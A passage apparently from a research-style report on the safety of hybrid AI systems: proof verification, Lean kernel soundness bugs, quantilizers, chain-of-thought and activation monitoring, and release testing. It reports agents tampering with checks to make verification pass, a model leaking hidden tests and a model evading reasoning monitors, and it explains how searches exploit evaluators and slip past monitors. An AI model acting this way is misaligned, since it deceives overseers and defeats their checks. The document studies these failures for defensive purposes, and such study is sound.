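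Results improved again in 2026. Bursuc's nine models had together solved 25% of the 189 tasks in the Lean version of Verina. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 55% on Verina with a small computing budget, by combining automatic solvers with Lean proofs. The two scores aren't directly comparable, partly because *WybeCoder* also counts proofs that a task is impossible. Its system also verified heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm.

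*Vero* tests whole software projects. Ye and colleagues adapted 43 real projects, including blockchain protocols and distributed systems, into Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. One specification for a bank's ledger requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. A program could meet that specification and still empty everyone else's account, so each project has many specifications, 63 on average.

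The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, wrote and fully proved 27 of the 43 projects within 90 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but most of its unfinished projects were far from complete. The remaining specifications tended to depend on the same few facts about the whole program, which the agent never found.

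Proofs were sometimes easier when agents could choose the code. In five cases, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one, and proved all 250 specifications. When they had to use the original algorithm, they proved only 201. This pressure towards simple code is useful, but a user who needed speed would have to add it to the specification.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, proved 100 tasks on another benchmark of software projects, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). That count includes proofs that rely on extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so the reader has to trust that they are true. A stricter count, which excludes proofs that use disallowed axioms, was 96, or 89 when the model worked at low effort.

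### Contracts around a neural network

Many useful programs call a neural network, and the network can return almost anything. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, handle this by putting a contract around each call. A contract states what the input must satisfy and what the output will then satisfy. SEVerA works in four stages:

1. A language model proposes the contracts and writes a fallback for each call, a piece of ordinary code that always meets the contract.
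2. The same model writes a program that uses the guarded calls.
3. Dafny's verifier checks the fallbacks, and checks that the whole program meets the user's specification whatever the networks return within their contracts.
4. Training adjusts the networks to do the task better.

When the program runs, it checks the network's output against the contract. If the output fails, the program sends the network a description of the error and prompts it again. After a fixed number of failures, it uses the fallback.

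One example is to find a formula that fits noisy measurements, when the user already knows that for $x \ge 0$ it must satisfy

$$f(x) \ge x^{0.8} \text{ if } x \le 1, \qquad f(x) \ge \sqrt{x} \text{ if } x \ge 1.$$

The language model wrote a program that returns $a x^d$, with small networks choosing $a$ and $d$. The contracts keep $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moves any value outside its range to the nearest endpoint. Since $a \ge 1$, the result is at least $x^d$. When $x$ is below 1, $x^d$ shrinks as $d$ grows, so $x^d \ge x^{0.8}$. When $x$ is above 1, $x^d$ grows with $d$, so $x^d \ge x^{0.5}$. The proof doesn't depend on the networks' weights, so training can't break it. Training produced $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which nearly reproduces the true formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

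The same method works for customer-service agents, which have to follow rules about refunds and bookings. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke such rules in 68% to 76% of interactions. SEVerA's agents broke none. They also beat the best earlier systems at the tasks themselves:

| Task | SEVerA | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hints so that Dafny programs verify | 97.0% | 86.9% |
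| Turning word problems into mathematical expressions | 66.0% | 44.7% |

In the airline part of the customer-service test, SEVerA succeeded 52.6% of the time with a small model of 8 billion parameters. The agent broke no rules in the remaining cases, which is much better than failing by breaking one, but it still failed the customer.

The network determines how often the program needs its fallback. If each output has a chance $q$ of meeting the contract, and the attempts are independent, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^K$. With five attempts, that is 3% for $q = 0.5$ and 59% for $q = 0.1$. The guarantee holds in both cases, but when $q = 0.1$ the user gets the fallback most of the time. For the Dafny task, the fallback returns the original program without hints, so the result is safe but no more useful than the input.

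Asking again until an output passes the rule checker is also a small search, so it can find gaps in the checker. SEVerA assumes that the user's checkers and its axioms about library functions are correct. One axiom, as the paper prints it, states that for every $x \le 1$ a higher exponent never gives a larger power. That is true between 0 and 1 but false for $-2$, because $(-2)^2 = 4$ is larger than $(-2)^1 = -2$. The mistake does not affect the formula example, which raises only positive numbers to powers, but the verifier could certify something false in a program that allowed negative bases.

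### Proofs about the network itself

Some systems have no safe fallback, or no time to switch to one, so the network has to be right the first time. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes languages in which a programmer can both write such a system and prove it safe. Her example is a car whose neural network controls the brakes as the car approaches a slower one.

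Let $p$ be the gap between the cars, $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $B$ a fixed rate of braking. Braking at $B$ uses up $v^2/2B$ of the gap before it stops closing, so the car is safe if it starts with

$$p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

and brakes at least that hard. At 20 metres per second, with $B$ equal to 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. Komendantskaya divides the proof into three parts:

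- For every allowed input, the network's output is in the range that represents hard enough braking.
- After conversion from the network's scale of −1 to 1 into physical units, that output means braking at $B$ or more.
- Any controller that brakes at $B$ or more keeps the cars apart.

A specialized network verifier can check the network, while reasoning about the cars' motion needs a prover that handles differential equations. Vehicle, a language Komendantskaya describes, connects the two kinds of tool, but it currently supports only one of each and can't prove the car example from start to finish.

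Network verifiers also have bugs, and rounding errors can lead them to accept false claims. A mature verifier is too complicated to prove correct, so researchers modified one, Marabou, to output evidence for each result. They then wrote a small checker for this evidence in a language that let them prove the checker correct. This follows Tegmark and Omohundro's plan of trusting only a small checker. It also verifies a network directly, which Tegmark and Omohundro had mostly hoped to avoid, but a braking controller with two inputs is far simpler than a language model.

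### Flaws in proof checkers

An AI that can't prove a false theorem might still get a checker to accept one. In 2026, people using AI found several ways to do this in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw in Lean's kernel that a malicious program could use to prove anything. The program had to run alongside the kernel, where it already had easier ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect comparator, a tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. The developers fixed the kernel on 22 July.

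A more serious case followed within days. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture, which is still unsolved, states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel had failed to check certain complicated data types properly. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

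This time comparator didn't help, as Lean (2026) acknowledges. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this flaw but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers have since fixed the flaw in their checker. Using two checkers protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to fool both, but less well against a search for a proof that both will accept.

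Parts of Lean outside the kernel matter too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tiny bogus proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof exploits a fault in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. The company's researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers corrected it in a test release of version 4.34.

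Verified software can also fail outside the verified part. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an automated search for bad inputs to a file-compression library with proofs in Lean. A 156-byte file could make Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs, write past the end of its memory. Another input could crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had proved correct. The search found no error in the proved code.

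People found and reported the flaws in these cases, but AI agents also exploit weak checks while trying to complete ordinary tasks. Banerjee and colleagues cite agents that were supposed to add hints to a Dafny program but quietly changed its starting values, which made it easier to verify. A checker that compared the text missed the change, so SEVerA compares the structure of the original and edited programs. Bursuc and colleagues block attempts to switch off the proof checker or to replace a requirement with one that is always true. In *Vero*, the grader rejected proofs as cheating for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove. The grader copied each agent's work into a fresh project so that agents couldn't alter the specifications, and it allowed only approved axioms.

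A system like AlphaProof learns from whatever the kernel accepts. If its search found one of these flaws during training, it would receive the same reward as for a real proof and could learn to use the flaw again. Small checkers make this less likely, which is a good reason to write them.

### From a proof to the physical world

A proof about the braking car covers every speed and gap in its range, but it assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. If the road is icy and they can manage only 2, the car needs 100 metres to stop instead of 40, and it will crash if it starts braking with a gap of 45 metres. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its model of the car is wrong.

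Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a general objection to safety proofs. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model that connects the symbols to the world. The most worrying threats involve things as complicated as the human body, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model them accurately enough or measure the starting conditions a model would need.

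Engineers would reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact. If the designers assume icy roads everywhere, the car will always keep the longer distance, and the proof will also cover dry roads. Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding limits on a model's errors as a key unsolved problem, and they want sensors whose readings people can trust. Cautious limits work for brakes because engineers can measure the worst case. They are much harder to find for an AI that talks to people, because nobody knows how persuasive its words could be in the worst case.

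The names in a formal model can also mislead. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, its network might learn to report pedestrians as red lights, and the car would still stop correctly. If someone then used the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could drive at a pedestrian while obeying its formal rules.

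What a proof leaves to trust depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the proof takes on trust |
|---|---|
| The program never writes outside its own memory | The language's runtime and the hardware |
| A function meets its contract on every allowed input | That the contract has no missing clause |
| No action by a software agent breaks the refund rules | That the rule checker is correct |
| A network always brakes hard enough | The sensors, the brakes and the road |
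| An AI never causes serious harm | A definition of harm and a model of everything the AI can affect |

People can already prove claims like those in the first four rows, at least for small systems. *Vero* shows that such proofs are starting to extend to whole software projects, although it leaves out most protocols in which several processes run at once. Nobody has the definition or the model needed for the last row, and better provers won't supply them.

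Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as computer security. They say it is easy to specify that nobody can enter a system without valid credentials. Proving that real software meets this specification would remove many ways for an AI to break in. It wouldn't stop an AI that persuaded an employee to hand over a password, because the password is a valid credential. They recognize that AI could manipulate people, so they want secure hardware to enforce precise conditions on dangerous actions, with no small group of people able to override those conditions.

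Some proponents of provable safety would like machines that make DNA to refuse any order without a proof of safety. A manufacturer could build a version of this now by giving the machine a list of approved sequences and proving that it makes nothing else. That would stop an AI from ordering a new virus, as long as the hardware is secure. Biologists would still have to use experiments and judgement to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof would not detect their mistakes.

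## Whether safety methods built for language models carry over

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI system won't cause serious harm, so developers rely on weaker methods. They train language models on ratings of their answers, read the models' written reasoning, examine activity inside the network, and test each model before release. Developers designed these methods for systems in which one language model produces whatever the user sees. Some planners contain no language model, and in a hybrid system the language model may only supply candidates to a search, or it may write a program that then runs without it.

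### Training on feedback

Training on ratings from people or another AI makes a language model give highly rated kinds of answers more often. A model that gave a harmful answer one time in 50 before this training might give one only one time in 10,000 afterward. That rate may be acceptable if each user sees a single sample.

As with Turner's misleading plans, rare outputs become likely when a search draws many samples. If each is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, a search over $n$ samples meets at least one harmful output with probability

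$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful candidate each time it is sampled, the chance of at least one harmful candidate in 10,000 independent samples is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. At that scale, the evaluator will usually receive at least one harmful candidate, even from a model that seems safe on average.

Best-of-$n$ search returns a harmful candidate only if it gets the highest score. If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and scores are unrelated to harm, the chosen output is harmful at the same rate. In the worst case, the evaluator always ranks harmful candidates first, which multiplies the risk by at most $n$.

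| Samples | Scores unrelated to harm | Harmful candidates always win | Upper limit, $n \times p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 100% |

A sales agent scored on revenue is close to the worst case, because deceptive pitches sell more. Further training would help, but a larger search can cancel the gain. If training made the model one-tenth as likely to produce a harmful sample, the chance of finding one in a search over 10,000 samples would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but a search over 100,000 would raise it back to 63%.

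The limit of $n$ doesn't hold for an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. If a slightly harmful program scores well, the model receives it as an example to improve on, and raters may never have seen answers to prompts that contain such examples.

When a model writes a program that runs without it, training the model on feedback affects only how it writes the program. The training may lead the model to refuse to write malware, but it doesn't add a similar safeguard to the programs the model does write. It probably wouldn't have prevented the clinic's scheduling code, since a rater who saw the three edits one at a time could have approved each of them.

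Training a language model on human ratings reinforces habits it learned from human text, but a planner that isn't a language model has no such habits. Developers could train a network on people's ratings and use it as the planner's cost function. The planner would then favor plans that the network overrates, which is how Gao's searches ended up with worse answers.

### Choosing at random among good options

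A designer can also limit how strongly the search selects. To do this, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to maximizers, called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

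A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people already trust, such as a careful employee. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that part at random:

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

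No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. So if $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that an action does,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 1/100$, expected harm is at most 100 times the base level. This bound holds even if the designer can't recognize which actions are harmful.

The price is performance. If scores under the base distribution follow a normal curve, the chosen action scores this far above the average one:

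| Fraction $q$ | Limit on expected harm | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 times the base level | 1.75 |
| 1/100 | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 times | 3.37 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 4.95 |

Raising $q$ from one in a million to one in 100 loses almost half of the improvement in score but makes the limit on harm 10,000 times stricter. That could be a good trade for a sales agent, but it is a bad one in research, where often only the rarest candidates are useful. If a record-breaking solution turns up once in a million samples, a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ will return it about once in 10,000 attempts.

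An engineer could approximate this by drawing 10,000 candidates, ranking them, and choosing one of the top 100 at random. With the language model from the first table, the 10,000 candidates would still include a harmful one 63% of the time, but the chance of choosing one would be at most 1%. Choosing the best of 100 candidates also multiplies harm by at most 100, although its average score is slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations.

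The guarantee depends on the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer whose base treats every option as equally likely. The limit of $1/q$ still applies, but nothing makes disastrous options rare in that base. *When to use quantilization* identifies another condition. The quantilizer gives the best guaranteed minimum under the assumption, made in Taylor's original setting, that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse.

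A related design, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), deals with false reward readings. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is high enough. If one of 100 such states has an inflated reading, the agent has a 1% chance of picking it, while an agent that maximizes observed reward would go straight to it. The exploration step rules out uses such as hospital robots, which can't safely try everything once.

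Quantilizing one step at a time gives much weaker protection than quantilizing whole plans. If a planner picks at random from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, each choice at most doubles the probability of a harmful step, but a complete harmful plan could become $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely. A tree search that builds plans move by move would therefore need a limit that applies to the finished plan.

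### Searching for safe answers

Selection can also reduce harm, if the evaluator scores safety. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tested this on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used an attack designed to make it answer harmful requests, while a smaller model scored the safety of its candidate answers. Each search had the same computing budget. The figures show how often the attack still succeeded on two collections of requests:

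| Defence | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, helped least. It has to score many partial answers at every step, which uses up the compute budget, while best-of-n scores each answer once. SAFFRON-1 is a beam search with a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single pass. It also excludes tokens that never appeared in the scorer's training data, because their scores would be arbitrary and a search could easily exploit them.

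Widening SAFFRON-1's search from 1 partial answer to 64 cut the attack's success rate from 82.7% to 33.6%. But the experiments limited answers to 32 tokens, so they show little about long tasks.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a system that sets a fixed limit on the total harm in each answer. A learned model scores harmful text as the answer is generated, and the scores add up. Once the total reaches the limit, the answer receives a penalty so large that usefulness can't make up for it. This avoids the problem with the hospital robot's weighted sum, in which enough time saved could outweigh a near miss with a patient. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within the limit, and a beam search keeps the most promising continuations.

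InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with a finite cost stays within the budget with probability one, but a practical search can fall short of that ideal, as it did with Alpaca-7B. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee holds when users try to break the model's safety training.

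The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the 100% means that every answer satisfied that model. An answer that it wrongly scored as harmless would count as a success. A judge that the search doesn't use, like the hidden tests in SpecBench, would give better evidence.

Both methods also rely on scoring unfinished text, which is harder when the text is a program. Half of a scheduling program may contain nothing objectionable, and the harm may appear only when the finished program is run with a full waiting room.

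### Reading the reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring uses an automatic system to read a language model's written reasoning and flag signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere explain why this can work and why it may stop working.

Part of the explanation is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it again. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of reasoning longer than 100 steps has to pass through the written text at some point. On hard enough tasks, the model therefore needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning,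 but it doesn't have to, so a monitor can't rely on it.

The text is also usually readable, because the model learned to write from people. Korbak and colleagues list several things that could change this. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift from ordinary language. Training the reasoning to look good could make it less honest. New architectures could let models do long reasoning internally.

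An outer search adds its own memory. AlphaEvolve can build a complicated program over thousands of calls to its language model, so no single call has to contain the whole plan. Most of that memory is readable because it consists of programs and scores. But the selection rule determines which programs are kept, so that decision doesn't appear in any chain of thought. In the bakery example, the language model might have suggested dropping distant orders to simplify the route. A monitor would find no bad intention in that reasoning, because there was none. The search kept the program because it had the best average lateness.

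*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two properties of written reasoning. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow it, and coverage is whether it includes what the reader needs to get from the question to the answer. A hybrid's reasoning can be legible and still have a gap in coverage, because even a complete account of how the model wrote the winning candidate doesn't explain why it won.

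A monitor is much more useful for stopping a search than for filtering out bad candidates. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit the evaluator and the monitor catches 95% of those. A search over 10,000 candidates will produce about 100 exploits, and the monitor will miss about 5. If the system discards the flagged candidates and continues, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is over 99%, and that exploit may well have the highest score. If the system instead stops after the first few flags, someone can fix the evaluator. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, where repeatedly using a monitor to find and patch exploits could gradually favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal them.

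Chain-of-thought monitoring can help while a language model is writing a program, but the model is no longer producing reasoning when the program runs, so people have to inspect the code. A planner that isn't a language model may never produce any reasoning in words, though an overseer may be able to check its predicted states. The safety argument in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires the most advanced AIs to "keep looking like LLMs", with reasoning that people can monitor. The paper suggests that if they don't, developers might train another model to translate a system's internal reasoning into text, but then developers would have to check the translations.

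Monitoring has already become harder in language models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, Astra's monitorability decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, although it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Several OpenAI researchers had co-written the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

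Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers had alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. If a 100-layer model ran through its layers four times, it could take 400 steps in a row without writing anything. The experts worried that other companies would take this design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily blame the design for making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

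### Reading activations

When a model's text reveals too little, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They often use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on those activations. Researchers used probes to read future moves from Leela's chess network and planned routes from the Sokoban network. A probe needs labelled examples, and the network has to represent the information in a form the probe can find. Korbak and colleagues expect that such methods will need further breakthroughs before people can rely on them to oversee AI agents.

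Probes don't require a language model, but a probe trained on one network won't work on another, and some concepts may not carry over. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about lying, so they may represent it in a way that a probe can detect. A network trained only to steer a robot may have no representation of lying, even if one of its plans would mislead someone.

When a language model proposes the candidates in a search, researchers can probe its activations as it writes each one to learn what it represents about that candidate. But ordinary code compares the candidates, so probing the model doesn't reveal that step. If the model writes a program that then runs without it, there are no activations to read unless the program calls a neural network.

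InferenceGuard guides its search with a small network that takes the language model's activations as input. This makes the network part of the evaluator, so the search can exploit the network's mistakes. A probe can give independent evidence only if the search doesn't use it to choose answers.

### Testing before release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against attempts to break its safety training and simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are useful if the released system behaves like the one tested.

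Putting a language model inside a search can turn up harmful outputs that tests of the model alone missed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000. A tester who looks at 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the model is then used in a search over 10,000 samples, most searches will include a harmful candidate.

A test with no failures can only show that the failure rate is probably low. As a rule of thumb, it takes about $3/x$ trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below $x$. Suppose a developer wants each 10,000-sample search to have at most a 1% chance of encountering a harmful candidate. The failure rate per sample would need to be below one in a million, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million samples without a failure.

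Testing the whole system is more practical. If about 300 complete searches returned nothing harmful, the system's failure rate would probably be below 1%. These searches would use the same 3 million samples, but people would have to judge only 300 results. They would also test what the search returns, which is where the harm comes from. The result would apply only to that evaluator and that search budget.

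Safety measures inside the search need testing too. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied searches for machine-learning models in which a language model, the critic, judged the options. Sometimes the search did better without the critic. The critic's random mistakes did little damage because the search kept its best result so far, but consistent mistakes in one direction did hurt. The paper recommends comparing the search with and without the critic at the budget people will use. The paper measured performance, not harm, but the same comparison would show whether a safety reviewer helps.

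Synthesized programs are the easiest hybrids to test because engineers can test the exact code that will run. Engineers can also reproduce a failure exactly and simulate years of use before anyone depends on the program. A planner with fixed weights and a fixed search budget has much the same advantage, but if it keeps learning after release, its test results gradually go out of date.

| Method | Language model only proposes | Program runs without the model | Planner isn't a language model |
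|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Makes harmful candidates rarer, but search can multiply the remaining risk | Affects only what the model writes | Ratings can become a cost function that the search exploits |
| Reading the reasoning | Covers the proposals, not the choice between them | Covers the writing; afterwards people read code | There may be no reasoning in words |
| Reading activations | Possible for each candidate | Possible only if the program calls a network | Possible, but needs new probes |
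| Testing before release | Must include the full search | Works well | Works until the system learns something new |

### Byrnes on the next kind of AI

Byrnes expects that these methods will not apply to the most dangerous AIs. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts a future type of AI that is closer to MuZero than to a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind game-playing system that plans with a learned world model. The AI Byrnes predicts would learn its behaviour through reward and keep learning as it works.

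He thinks training on feedback succeeds today because models first learn most of what they need by imitating human text. He illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult proof. A network with random weights would produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Learning from human text raises that to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and further training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On these figures, the probability rises by about 49.5 factors of ten, and imitation accounts for 47 of them. Feedback is a "gentle thumb on the scale" that favours some of the model's existing habits over others. An AI that never learned by imitation would have no decent habits for feedback to favour.

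Byrnes also suspects that training on checkable answers makes language models more competent but also more willing to lie and cheat. For tasks with a reliable evaluator, sampling many outputs and checking each one may be an alternative. If a model finds a proof 1% of the time, drawing 36 samples and running a proof checker on each would produce a valid proof about 30% of the time. In his figures, the extra training produces the same gain, but sampling doesn't change the model's weights and makes any particular output at most 36 times as likely. So even someone who accepts his account of imitation has a reason to prefer a modest outer search to more reward training, as long as nobody trains the model on the results.

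Byrnes also rejects using weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. He doesn't know how to make even a weak AI of the new kind trustworthy. A supervisor would also have to learn the stronger AI's new ideas in order to judge them, which might change the supervisor's own goals. Spot checks may not save much work either. If an AI has spent six months building a start-up, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned. This objection has less force where someone can check a result without knowing its history, as when a proof checker verifies a proof found by AlphaProof.

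Much of this is a forecast about a kind of AI that nobody has built. It gives good reason not to treat a language model's good behavior as evidence about how a future reward-trained planner would behave. It applies much less to a system like FunSearch, in which a language model with frozen weights proposes the programs.

### Agents that plan in language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic about systems built around language models. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) discusses agents in which ordinary code calls a language model repeatedly and stores goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town, and one decided to run in a local election and spent the day talking to voters. Anyone could read an agent's file to find out what it was trying to do.

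"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that agents that use a language model to plan avoid many problems with coded objectives. In one earlier experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. The robot learned to turn the brick over instead of stacking it. According to the paper, a language agent could be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and would use common sense to work out what was intended.

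This advantage disappears in a hybrid system if a coded evaluator makes the final choice. The bakery owner could put "deliver every order on time" in AlphaEvolve's prompt. The language model would interpret the instruction correctly, and it would influence the programs the model proposes, but the evaluator would still give the best score to the one with the lowest average lateness.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much language agents might reduce the risk that people lose control of AI permanently. They start from Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies four probabilities to get about 10% if someone develops human-level AI:

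$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.1.$$

If language agents cut the first and third numbers by a factor of ten and halve the second, the risk falls to 0.05%. If they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. These reductions are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument. The two results differ by a factor of almost 40, so the calculation doesn't show how much safer the design is.

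One concern is that the language model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, but many agents now receive instructions about the tools they can use. Their stronger reply is that if the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, any long-term plan has to be stored in the agent's memory, where people can read it. That applies to FunSearch, but not to AlphaProof when it continues training on a hard problem. People also might not notice a plan that they can read. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol openly submitted work in which it had hidden code that leaked secret tests.

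Anyone reading a system's stored text also has to know how the system uses it. If the code did the opposite of every stored instruction, a file of good instructions would produce harmful behavior.

For extra protection, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a second language model grade each plan for danger. If a plan fails, the agent stops and people investigate. Stopping matters because an agent that kept proposing plans until one passed would be searching for the grader's mistakes.

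A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online asked about attacks on the underlying language model, and whether language agents could compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that these agents may do worse at tasks that require practical skill or experiment, and suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning to do narrow jobs. People could still read the agent's plan, but how a module carried out its part would be hidden in its weights.

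### What a search can record

The stored candidates that help people understand an evolved program also show which alternatives the search evaluated and rejected. A language model used alone doesn't produce a comparable record. Developers can sample it again to see what else it might have written, but they can't list the alternatives it evaluated before answering.

These records can reveal gaming even when the final result looks respectable. In the worst run of the IBM study, a simple chart of the scores would have shown how many candidates had the score produced by one exploit.

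Rejected plans can help people predict future behaviour. Someone who only watches the hospital robot will see that it stays away from patients, but someone who reads the record of its plans will also see that the corridor route scored only 30 points higher than the waiting room route, with each point worth one second of travel. If cleaning work in the corridor delayed the robot by more than 30 seconds, it would go through the waiting room.
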